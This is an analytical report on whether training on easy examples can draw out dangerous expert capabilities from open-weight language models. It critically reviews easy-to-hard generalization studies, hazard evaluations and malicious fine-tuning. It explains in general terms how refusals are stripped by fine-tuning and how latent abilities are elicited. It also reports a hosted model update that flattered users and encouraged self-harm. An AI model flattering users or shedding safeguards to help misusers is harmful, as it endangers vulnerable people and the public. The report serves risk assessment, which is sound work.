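# Easy Training Examples and Dangerous Expert Capabilities in Open-Weight AI Models

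## The question and the terms it uses

Easy-to-hard generalization means that an AI model improves on hard problems after training only on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found it in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, they gave the models school science questions with answers, some at third-grade level, and the models then did better on college questions in science and mathematics. The open question is whether the same thing happens in fields where expert knowledge is dangerous, such as parts of biology or breaking into computer systems. If it does, someone with little money and no expert data could make a downloadable model more capable in those fields than its developer's tests showed.

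Training a model normally takes correct answers, which are slow and expensive to get in specialised fields. Hase and colleagues point out that on some physics problems, even people with doctorates or studying for them can be wrong as often as 40% of the time. The problem of giving a model useful feedback on work that people cannot reliably mark is called scalable oversight. Hase and colleagues hoped to find that easy examples with trustworthy answers provide most of the benefit of hard ones, which would make this problem smaller.

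Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a more ambitious version in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They ask how people could train AI systems to do safety research when human judgement of that research is systematically flawed. One of their two routes is to train on related tasks that people can mark and trust that the ability carries over to the research. For example, a model might practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. They worry that nobody can directly measure whether the ability carried over, because nobody can mark the harder task.

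Easy-to-hard generalization also matters to people who test models for hazards. They can usually mark the answers, but they don't know how hard somebody else will work on the model afterwards, and easy-to-hard generalization would make that work easier. Hase and colleagues look forward to models that do well in biology, chemistry and medicine without much expert time, but they acknowledge "dual use" concerns, meaning that the same improvement can serve harmful ends.

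### Base models, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, describes the first stage, pre-training, as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but mainly continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to follow requests, and usually to refuse harmful ones. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people have used.

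Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to turn base models into instruction-tuned ones, and a hospital might use it to adapt a model to its own style of medical notes. It costs much less than pre-training because the model already has broad knowledge.

In-context learning means putting a few worked examples into the prompt before the real question. The model's answers improve as long as the examples stay in the prompt, but its parameters don't change. Ten short examples can contain very little college-level knowledge, so when they produce a large gain on college questions, the model probably already had most of what it needed.

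A question can be "easy" or "hard" for people, which researchers can judge by its school grade level, or for models, which they can judge by how many models get it wrong. The two rankings can differ, so any result about easy examples depends on which one the experimenters used.

### Open weights and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. People often call such models open source, though most developers don't release the training data and code. A hosted model stays on its developer's machines, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Some companies offer intermediate access by letting customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

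The company that hosts a model can screen inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts and correct a fault for every user at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month.

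Sites that distribute models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers. But people who have already saved copies can still run them or post them elsewhere.

Safeguards are also easier to remove because the user has the whole model. Some are filters on requests and answers that run outside the model, and a person who runs it at home can leave them out. Others are built into the weights by fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, and further fine-tuning can undo that. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, so a defender can only hope to make the job onerous. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that even harmless fine-tuning on ordinary data can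 accidentally weaken a model's refusals. People also get round the refusals of hosted models with contrived prompts, and sometimes through the fine-tuning that a company offers its customers, but the company has some chance of noticing and can respond.

Open release can still be worthwhile. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and open weights give universities, small companies and speakers of languages that large developers neglect access to something close to it. Bengio and colleagues write that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. But they estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so the tests a developer runs before release matter a good deal, because the developer can adjust little afterward. Z.AI published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model only after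 vetted security partners had examined it under controlled conditions and the company had finished its own safety evaluations.

### How developers test for hazards

A hazard evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biology or cyberattacks. Developers can't have someone attempt the harm, so they test the model on substitute tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Staff identify plausible ways a person could do great damage with a model's help, and the abilities each would require. They then assemble tasks that represent those abilities. They also set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which misuse becomes a real possibility, and translate it into a score on the tasks. If a model scores below the threshold, the developer argues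 that it lacks the ability and needs no special protection.

Many of these tasks are proxy benchmarks, harmless tests whose scores stand in for a dangerous ability. Even if a benchmark is a good proxy, a low score shows only that the model failed under the conditions of the test, and Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in far more effort than the testers did. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues more generally that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test set-up unless it comes with an account of how the testers drew the ability out. The evaluation group Apollo Research, which the audit cites, has observed that models often fail on a bare question and succeed once testers add tools or better prompts. An ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting is called a latent capability, and bringing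 it out through prompts, tools or training is called elicitation.

Testers of a hosted model can at least examine something close to the system people will use. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should instead assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, and should set lower thresholds than for hosted models. They write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, while simulated attacks give "tighter upper bounds". The claim about simulated attacks is too strong, because an attack shows only what one team achieved and a better team may achieve more. Simulated attacks therefore also give a lower bound, though a more informative one.

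Evaluators call this kind of training adversarial fine-tuning, and OpenAI calls it malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss before release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

Even an accurate high score does not show how much harm a release would do. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already allow. A model that only repeats what anyone can easily get elsewhere adds little. The idea is sensible but hard to apply, because someone has to predict how people will use a model before its release. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases accumulate. If each of ten successive releases helps misusers slightly more than the last, each may seem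 acceptable on its own, but the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first.

### Three reasons why a score can rise

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 questions from a proxy benchmark. The model refuses 40 and gets 30 of the other 60 right. After fine-tuning, it answers all 100 and gets 65 right. Its score has more than doubled, but its knowledge may not have, because some of the increase comes from answering questions it previously refused.

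Much of that rise came from the model no longer refusing questions. Before the training, it got half of the questions it answered right, so it would have scored 50 by answering all of them, assuming that the refused questions were no harder than the rest. The other 15 points came either from elicitation, in which training brings out knowledge the model already has, or from teaching, in which training gives the model knowledge it lacks.

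Refusals are the simplest of these to deal with, because a developer can test a version of the model that does not refuse. But the loss of refusals is not a measure of danger, because a model can stop refusing and still be unable to give useful answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models can respond to safety prompts with incoherent text, and that automated judges are unreliable on such text.

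Telling elicitation from teaching is harder, and depends largely on what the training examples contained. If they included the answers, the model may simply have learned them. If the examples were easy and the test hard, any specialist facts in the new answers must have come from somewhere else, most likely pre-training. The distinction is less clear for skills, since practice on two-step calculations might build a real ability to do eight-step ones. Hase and colleagues lean towards elicitation for their own results and do not conclude that easy examples taught the models entirely new skills.

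The distinction between teaching and eliciting a capability affects who could do the training. To teach a model a dangerous speciality, a misuser needs expert material, and anyone who has that material already has part of what the model was supposed to provide. Eliciting a capability the model already has may require much less.

### The argument about easy examples

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse open weights into four tiers. Ordinary users run models without modifying them. Skilled developers fine-tune models with public tools on a single machine. The third tier is professional teams, and the fourth is well-resourced actors, the only tier they describe as having proprietary data. This report is mainly concerned with low-resource adversaries, who have a small budget, ordinary technical skill and no scarce expert data. They roughly match the skilled developers.

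The argument is that a capable model learns expert knowledge of hazardous fields during pre-training, that ordinary tests miss part of this knowledge, and that training on a modest number of cheap, easy examples is enough to bring it out. A low-resource adversary can therefore get more from an open-weight model than its developer measured before release, and by the time anyone finds out, the developer cannot take the weights back.

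The second step matters a good deal. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need to obtain training data hinders misusers. The scarcity of expert examples offers some protection if nothing else works, but very little if easy examples work nearly as well. Researchers disagree about which is true, even for harmless subjects. Hase and colleagues found strong transfer, but *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that models trained on easier data "fail to generalize consistently to harder data".

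## Training on school questions, testing on college questions

Hase and colleagues claimed in a January 2024 paper, revised that August, that easy examples can give a model most of the improvement on hard questions that hard examples give. They gave a model easy questions with answers, separately gave it the same number of hard ones, and compared how well it then answered other hard questions. They also tested it without examples as a baseline.

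### Four sets of questions

The questions came from four public collections, and in each one Hase and colleagues had to decide what counted as easy and hard.

| Collection | Kind of question | Easy | Hard | Score without any knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | Multiple-choice science from US schools | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 25% |
| MMLU (five subjects) | Multiple-choice maths, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science | High school | College | 25% |
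| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no trivia that takes several facts to answer | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 54% |
| GSM8k | School maths problems with no answer options | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0% |

"Hard" means different things in these rows. The hard ARC questions cover eighth-grade science, and the study's main model answered 86% of all ARC questions correctly with no examples, so it had little room to improve. Only the MMLU questions reach college level, and there are just 603 of them.

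The table gives one way of ranking each collection by difficulty. The study used seven measures in all, though no collection had all seven. Six concern difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating from one to three, the kind of thinking required (from remembering a fact to evaluating), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh concerns difficulty for models, and counts a question as hard if several smaller models, given varying amounts of training, assign a low probability to the right answer.

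These measures correlate only weakly with one another. In ARC, the model-based measure had a correlation of at most 0.14 with any human measure, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the main model did worse on harder questions by almost every measure, so each seems to capture something real. Hase and colleagues concluded that researchers should not rely on model-based difficulty alone, but *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* relies on it alone and gets less favourable results.

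### Prompting that goes by the name of fine-tuning

Most of the experiments used the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023. Hase and colleagues also ran some checks on a chat version of the largest Llama-2 model, on Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral, and on Qwen-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. All are far weaker than the open-weight models of 2026.

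The researchers supplied the examples in three ways. The first was in-context learning, with ten examples in the prompt for ARC and MMLU and eight for the other two collections. The second was a linear classifier, which leaves the model unchanged. It takes the numbers the network computes internally for each possible answer and learns a weighted sum of them that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The third was a light form of fine-tuning on 160 examples. They would have liked to use more, but they couldn't test on college questions they had trained on.

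The headline result comes from the first of these, prompting. This is easy to miss because the published paper uses "finetuned" for all three methods. Hase (2024) explains in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a short summary for the Allen Institute for AI, that "training" there can mean putting examples in a prompt. So the paper's comparison of a model "finetuned" on easy data with one "finetuned" on hard data is usually between two prompts given to the same model, with the same parameters. This matters for hazard evaluations because a developer can put ten examples in a prompt as easily as a misuser can, and would then measure the same gain before release.

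### The supervision gap

To compare easy and hard examples, Hase and colleagues used a ratio that they call the supervision gap recovered:

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

All three terms are scores on hard questions. "Easy" is the score after easy examples, "hard" is the score after hard examples, and "none" is the score without any examples. Suppose a model gets 40 points unaided, 58 after easy examples and 60 after hard ones. Hard examples added 20 points and easy ones added 18, so the easy examples recovered 90% of the gap. The ratio is zero if easy examples do nothing and exceeds 100% if they do better than hard ones.

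The ratio doesn't measure how large the gap was. If the model instead scored 40 points unaided, 40.9 after easy examples and 41 after hard ones, the ratio would still be 90%, but hard examples would have added only one point, or six questions on a 600-question exam. A slightly different choice of examples could easily change the score by that much, which would make the ratio very different.

Something close to this happened with the middle-sized Llama-2. It got 38.0% of the college questions right unaided, 39.2% after high-school examples and 39.6% after college examples. That gives a ratio of 75%, but the gap between the unaided score and the score after college examples was only 1.6 points, or about ten questions. The smallest model went from 31.2% to 35.8% with high-school examples and 35.4% with college examples, a ratio of 109%. The largest model's ratio was 97%.

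Hase and colleagues conclude from these figures that easy examples remain effective as models grow, and Hase expects this to continue as models become more capable. The three ratios are not much evidence for a trend, since they fall and then rise, and one is based on ten questions. The raw scores are more convincing. At every size, models trained on high-school examples scored within 0.4 points of those trained on college examples.

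### How much the easy examples recovered

For the main result, Hase and colleagues prompted the largest Llama-2 model and made six comparisons. Three used ARC, with the questions ranked a different way each time, and easy examples recovered 96% to 100% of the gap. They recovered 97% in MMLU, 79% in GSM8k and 72% in StrategyQA. The paper's range of 70 to 100% comes from these six results.

The error margins are wide, however. The MMLU figure is 97% plus or minus 59 percentage points. The StrategyQA figure is 72% plus or minus 93 points, so the data don't rule out that easy examples recovered nothing on StrategyQA. Only ARC has any reasonably tight estimates, and its "hard" questions are at an eighth-grade level.

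The range also depends on which measures of difficulty are included. When Hase and colleagues ranked the StrategyQA questions by length, the model scored 60.7% with no examples, 64.2% with easy ones and 68.8% with hard ones, so easy examples produced only 43% of the improvement that hard examples did. When they ranked the same questions by difficulty for smaller models, the scores were 26.9%, 66.6% and 83.6%. That ratio is 70%, just inside the range, but the model still scored 17 points lower with easy examples than with hard ones. A fairly high ratio can therefore accompany a large shortfall as well as a tiny gain.

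The most striking comparison is the one between primary-school science and college exams. Here are the largest Llama-2's scores on the college questions, with ten examples in the prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | Score on college questions | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.3% | 0% |
| 3rd-grade science | 51.3% | 57% |
| 8th-grade science | 52.2% | 74% |
| High school | 53.5% | 97% |
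| College | 53.6% | 100% |

Hase and colleagues read the fall from 74% to 57% as a sign that easy examples may begin to fail when they are too easy. The fall amounts to 0.9 points, or about five questions. The whole gap between no examples and college examples is about 32 questions, and even with college examples the model got almost half of the exam questions wrong. Third-grade questions recovered 64% of the gap with Mixtral and more than 80% with Qwen and the chat version of Llama-2. There seems to be a decline, but it is small and varies from model to model.

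Small changes in a model's probabilities can produce gains like these, because multiple-choice scoring takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Hase and colleagues give the example of a college computer science question that the largest Llama-2 got wrong unaided, assigning the correct option a probability of 22.2%. After four high-school examples, it assigned the correct option 27.1% and the next most probable option 26.7%. This answer received full credit, though the model was still close to guessing.

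### Problems with several steps

Easy examples did less well on the maths problems in GSM8k. With eight easy examples in the prompt, the model solved 23.7% of the hard problems, about a sixth fewer than the 28.2% it solved with eight hard examples. Hase and colleagues point out that the two kinds of example come out level, at around 45%, if the test includes problems of every difficulty. This is because easy examples help more than hard ones do with easy problems, but the claim is about hard problems.

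A very low baseline also raises the ratio for GSM8k. Without examples, the model solved only 4.8% of the full range of problems, even with a prompt to work step by step. Eight worked examples can't have taught it arithmetic, so this score probably reflects how the model responded to that prompt more than its ability in maths. If the model had solved 15% of the hard problems unaided, the same two scores of 23.7% and 28.2% would have given a ratio of 66% instead of 79%.

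Fine-tuning on easy examples recovered only half of the gap on GSM8k. On MMLU, easy examples recovered 74% of the gap with fine-tuning and 69% with the linear classifier, compared with 97% with prompting. On ARC's school science questions, however, Hase and colleagues got slightly better results from fine-tuning on easy examples than on hard ones. The evidence for easy-to-hard generalization is therefore weaker for fine-tuning, which changes the model, at least outside school science.

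But the fine-tuning was not very effective overall. When Hase and colleagues used examples of mixed difficulty and tested on the full mix of MMLU questions, the model got 56.8% with ten examples in the prompt and 52.8% after fine-tuning on 160. Someone with more data who put more effort into fine-tuning might do considerably better, and the study doesn't show how much easy examples would contribute in that case.

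*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for planning problems. The researchers trained models on small problems and tested them on larger ones, measuring size by the number of steps and connections in a diagram of the plan. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning helped with the larger problems. Earlier studies of older models, which Hase and colleagues cite, had found hard examples more useful than easy ones. One found that GPT-3 models did better on GSM8k and StrategyQA when their prompts contained more complicated examples.

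### When hard answers cost more or contain more mistakes

The comparisons so far used equal numbers of easy and hard examples. In practice, hard examples take longer to write and contain more errors. Hase and colleagues ran two experiments with the linear classifier to see how much this matters.

In the first, they assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one. They varied the number of examples from 10 to 320 and compared scores on hard questions at equal cost, for example 20 hard examples against 40 easy ones. Training on the easy examples gave higher scores more often than not. In two of the five comparisons (StrategyQA, and ARC when ranked by the kind of thinking required), hard examples eventually caught up or did better.

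The paper justifies its assumption that college questions cost twice as much as high-school ones partly by noting that MMLU contains 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones in these subjects. This is weak evidence, because the number of questions collected doesn't show what each one cost. But the true ratio in a specialised field could well be higher than two, which would favour easy examples even more.

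In the second experiment, Hase and colleagues used MMLU and gave some training examples wrong answers, twice as often for hard questions as for easy ones. Easy examples became the better choice once 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard answers were wrong. These error rates are high but not absurd. The researchers cite estimates that experts get about 90% on MMLU and no more than 72% on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions.

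These experiments help someone who can afford both easy and hard data decide which to buy. A low-resource adversary has no hard examples, so the useful comparison for them is between easy examples and none. Compared with no examples, high-school examples in the prompt raised the largest Llama-2's score on the college questions by 5.2 points, and third-grade examples raised it by 3.0.

### Whether the models only learned the answer format

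A few examples are enough for a base model to treat the text as an exam with one correct letter per question. One objection is that the examples may teach only this format, in which case their difficulty would hardly matter.

Research on in-context learning gives this objection some support. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the examples' correct answers with random ones "barely hurts performance" on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The layout of the examples, the set of possible answers and the kind of text mattered much more. If random answers work nearly as well as correct ones, the models can't be learning much from the answers.

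In the January version of their paper, Hase and colleagues replied that third-grade questions from one collection had improved scores on college questions from another. This doesn't really settle the matter, because they used the same prompt layout for both collections. The published version has a better test, in which they had ChatGPT write trivial questions, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny, in the same format as the exams and used these as the examples. If only the format mattered, the trivial questions should have worked as well as the real ones.

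On the college questions, trivial examples helped slightly less than high-school or college ones. The largest Llama-2 scored 48.8% with no examples, 52.7% with trivial ones, 54.0% with high-school ones and 53.6% with college ones. Mixtral scored 48.6%, 53.0%, 56.6% and 55.9%. On StrategyQA, hard examples made almost no difference to Llama-2's score (61.0%, against 60.9% with none), while trivial ones raised it to 65.3% and easy ones to 67.5%. Because the scores varied with the difficulty of the examples while the format stayed the same, Hase and colleagues conclude that format alone cannot explain their results.

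This conclusion is correct but incomplete, because the same results show that format explains much of the gain. On the college questions, the trivial examples produced three quarters of the largest gain for Llama-2 and more than half of it for Mixtral. On StrategyQA, they produced about two thirds of the largest gain for both models. Trivial questions, such as what colour the sky is, raised Llama-2's score by 3.9 points and Mixtral's by 4.4, compared with 3.0 and 4.2 for third-grade science questions. These differences are too small to show that trivial questions are better, but there is no sign that third-grade science helped with college science in any way that the trivial questions did not.

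In a sense, this result is even more favourable to a misuser, who might not need relevant examples at all. But a developer is likely to have already measured a gain that any sensible prompt produces. The developer's tests might miss the part of the gain that depends on the subject matter of the examples, but in these experiments that part was a few points at most.

### The latent-knowledge explanation and its limits

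Hase and colleagues explain their results as elicitation. They think that training examples of any difficulty can bring out knowledge the model already has, and suggest that the examples lead a model to use an internal representation of whether a statement is true. If a model represents truth in the same way for third-grade science and college physics, examples from one would help with the other. This would also explain why older research found less transfer, since the older models had learned much less during pre-training and so had less knowledge to bring out.

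They say they were looking for knowledge the models probably had, not answers to questions on which the training data had nothing relevant, so they treat the score after hard examples as an upper bound. The bound isn't strict, because easy examples sometimes beat hard ones, and ten hard examples are unlikely to bring out everything a model knows. A ratio of 100% therefore means that easy examples did as well as a small number of hard ones. Other kinds of experiment are needed to find out whether training brought out an ability or taught it.

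If easy examples direct a model towards the truth, they should still do so when the questions contain distractions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on a newer Llama model in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a linear classifier on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8k problem. In some versions, they added punctuation to one solution, changed its tense, or mentioned that a character agreed with it. The most noticeable distractions made the results worse. They also tried several other methods, including some that use no answers, and none was reliable.

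Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier experiments used unusually tidy data, in which nothing stands out more than whether an answer is true, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Their classifier judged finished solutions rather than having the model write its own, so their experiment doesn't directly repeat the 2024 study. Still, their work gives reason to doubt that easy examples reliably point a model towards the truth, and practical work in any field is much less tidy than an exam.

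Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check whether the test questions were in the models' pre-training data. If they were, the easy examples may have prompted a model to reproduce memorised answers, which would be of little use to anyone with a new problem. The results for Qwen provide some evidence of this. Its score on the hard StrategyQA questions rose from 55.7% to about 85% with either easy or hard examples, and Hase and colleagues think the developer had probably trained it on StrategyQA. They recommend that later studies use private questions, or questions written after the models' training data ends.

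They also tested nothing above college level, because they needed correct answers to score the models against. They warn that the results may not extend to questions that people can't reliably answer with any amount of effort, such as unsolved problems in science. A hazard evaluation doesn't need to include such questions, but it does need to include long tasks in which one mistake can ruin the rest. The closest tasks in the 2024 study were school maths problems with up to eleven steps.

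## Contrary results when difficulty is measured by what models get wrong

In November 2025, Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues at Brown and Harvard published *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, whose results conflict with those of the 2024 study. They fine-tuned models on questions of one difficulty level and tested them on all the others. The models improved mainly on questions about as hard as the ones they had trained on. They improved less on much harder or much easier questions, and sometimes did worse than before training.

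Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, while Kordi and colleagues ranked questions only by how well models had answered them.

### How item response theory ranks questions

Kordi and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It starts from a table of right and wrong answers and estimates how able each student is and how difficult each question is, both at once. Here the students are language models. In the simplest version, called the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

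P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. Only the difference between them matters. A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1, a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, and a 12% chance on a question of difficulty 3. A stronger model, with an ability of 3, would have a 50% chance on that last question. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that best explain the answers.

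Kordi and colleagues used models' answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that has run the same tests on thousands of open-weight models. They also tried versions of the method with extra parameters, such as a parameter for lucky guesses, but these gave strange results. The four-parameter version put questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also favours the simplest version, which most reliably chose MMLU questions in one language that would rank models correctly in another.

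If every AI model has answered every question, the simplest version of the method ranks questions in the same order as a count of how many models got each one wrong. Readers can therefore think of "difficulty" in this study as roughly the failure rate.

The ranking seems stable. When Kordi and colleagues recalculated it from a random quarter of the models, the order of the questions hardly changed. Two newer Qwen3 models, which weren't used to make the ranking, also did worse on the questions ranked as harder. But a random quarter of one leaderboard contains the same mix of models as the whole, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that a question's difficulty could change as models improve.

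### Training on a tenth of the questions at a time

The experiment used six collections of questions. Kordi and colleagues sorted each one by difficulty and cut it into ten bins of equal size.

| Collection | Kind of question | Models used to rank it | Questions per bin (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | School science | 5,611 | 117 |
| GSM8k | School maths problems | 5,870 | 132 |
| MATH | Competition maths, hardest official level only | 4,437 | 132 |
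| MMLU-Pro | Expert-level questions in many subjects | 4,359 | 1,203 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 4,354 | 525 |
| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries, with questions | 4,433 | 76 |

They then took seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each bin. They tested each copy on the other nine bins and subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning. This produced a ten-by-ten grid of gains and losses for each model and collection.

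The gains cluster around the diagonal of the grid, where the training and test questions are about equally difficult. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the largest Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring easy bins, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. Training on hard questions was no more reliable. On BBH, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy questions. On ARC, there was almost no change in either direction, and on GSM8k, transfer was moderate for the Qwen models but there was hardly any for the Llama ones. Larger models scored higher overall but did not transfer noticeably better.

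I would trust this general pattern more than any single number in the grids.

ARC, GSM8k, MATH and MuSR all have small bins, and in MuSR a single question changes a score by more than a point. Kordi and colleagues also set every random seed to the same value, which suggests that they trained each model on each bin only once. Still, similar patterns in seven models are unlikely to be due to chance.

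The main results exclude two further collections because their bins were too small for the models to learn much. One of these, GPQA-Extended, has graduate-level science questions that come closest to the expert knowledge that matters for hazard evaluations, but it provides no real evidence either way.

A model's score can fall after fine-tuning for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues first fine-tuned models on the answers or solutions supplied with MATH, every model got significantly worse, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones written by a Qwen or Llama model. An unfamiliar style of answer can evidently lower scores by itself, and may have contributed to some of the losses in other collections, though the researchers did not test this.

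### People and models find different questions hard

Kordi and colleagues compared their ranking with school grades, expert ratings, question length and other human measures. Most of the correlations were below 0.3, and some were negative. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8k. But in MMLU-Pro, longer answers went with slightly easier questions, and in MATH, the number of steps had almost no relationship with difficulty.

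Some questions' grade levels don't match their difficulty for models. One third-grade question asks what happens to a ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already rolling. It was in the hardest bin, and large Llama and Qwen models got it wrong. The easiest bin included an eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of dams and a postgraduate question about depositing thin films. Wrong answer keys could explain a few such cases, but Kordi and colleagues found no systematic problem when they checked samples from the hardest bins. In GSM8k they found five mislabelled questions, under 4% of the bin.

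Both kinds of difficulty matter for the argument about low-resource adversaries. Difficulty for humans affects which examples these adversaries can get, but a model needs help only with questions it tends to get wrong. If nearly every model already answers a postgraduate question correctly, training can do little to improve performance on it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated transfer because it used human measures of difficulty, only two or three difficulty levels, and a narrower range of tasks. These suggestions are reasonable, but they did not repeat their experiment with school grades or with two levels to see whether they would get the 2024 result. The explanations that follow are therefore inferences from the designs of the two studies.

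If human and model difficulty barely correlate, a set of questions that people find easy will contain many that models find hard. The "easy" training examples and "hard" test questions in the 2024 study were then probably both mixtures of easy and hard by the standards of the 2025 study. The training and test sets would have overlapped in model difficulty, and gains are largest when the two are similar in this respect. Neither group tested this by fine-tuning on questions that are easy for people and sorting the test results by model difficulty.

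This can't be the whole explanation, because easy examples also produced a large gain when Hase and colleagues ranked the StrategyQA questions by difficulty for smaller models. But the starting score on those yes-or-no questions was well below chance, so the ranking had selected questions that mislead models that are given no examples. The examples also showed the model how to reason before answering, which it had not done in the baseline test. Under those conditions, almost any sensible examples might have produced a large gain.

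The studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues mostly used base models, which often do badly simply because they don't treat the prompt as a task. Eight worked examples of mixed difficulty raised the largest Llama-2's score on GSM8k from 4.8% to 56.2%. An instruction-tuned model already treats a maths problem as a task, so the models in the 2025 study had less room for this kind of improvement. Fine-tuning could also harm them more because, unlike prompting, it can disturb habits learned in earlier training. Hase and colleagues did find a high ratio with one chat model, but the ratio can be high even when the gain is small.

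The choice of comparison may matter most. Suppose an instruction-tuned model scores 60 on hard questions, 61 after training on easy ones, and 61 after training on hard ones. Easy data recovered 100% of the supervision gap by the 2024 measure but added one point by the 2025 measure, which looks like almost no transfer. Both descriptions of these scores are correct. Kordi and colleagues left the diagonal of each grid blank to avoid testing models on their own training questions, so they could not calculate the 2024 ratio exactly.

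Each study covers part of what a hazard evaluator would want to know. The 2024 study mostly used examples that are easy for people, and the 2025 study measured the improvement over the original model.

### Training a judge on easy problems

Both studies mainly trained models to copy correct answers. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) also trained a reward model, a separate model that scores solutions, on the theory that judging a solution is easier than writing one. They used the full MATH collection, which has official difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and trained the reward model on levels 1 to 3, which they counted as easy. They then used its scores on harder problems, either to choose among many attempts or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely.

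A 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, with human supervision only on easy problems, solved 34.0% of the test problems. The best earlier result from training on all levels was 33.0%. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came on easy problems. The score on levels 1 to 3 rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, while the score on levels 4 and 5 rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three problems. With a different set of training solutions, the score on levels 4 and 5 rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven problems.

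Choosing among attempts helped more in a programming test. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model and its judge on introductory problems. The model solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one attempt and 10.7% when the judge chose from 16 attempts.

Sun and colleagues also report results for ordinary fine-tuning, which look fairly similar to the 2024 study's. Their larger maths model solved 32.2% of problems across all levels after training on easy ones, compared with 35.4% after training on everything. They too started from base models and compared easy data with fuller data. This fits the explanation above but doesn't show which difference matters.

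### When the hardest examples help most

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) seems to directly contradict the 2024 title. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye had each model attempt every training problem several times, ranked the problems by how often it failed, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on only a tenth of them. On GSM8k, training on the hardest tenth improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 34 points, compared with 3.5 for the easiest tenth.

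Training on hard problems helped more because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and learns from the difference between good and bad ones. If every attempt is correct, it has nothing to learn from. For the Qwen3 model, 34% of the training steps on hard problems contained a mixture of right and wrong attempts, compared with 4% on easy problems. A Llama model that started with a much lower score still got many of the "easy" problems wrong, and it gained almost as much from the easiest tenth (37 points) as from the hardest (40 points).

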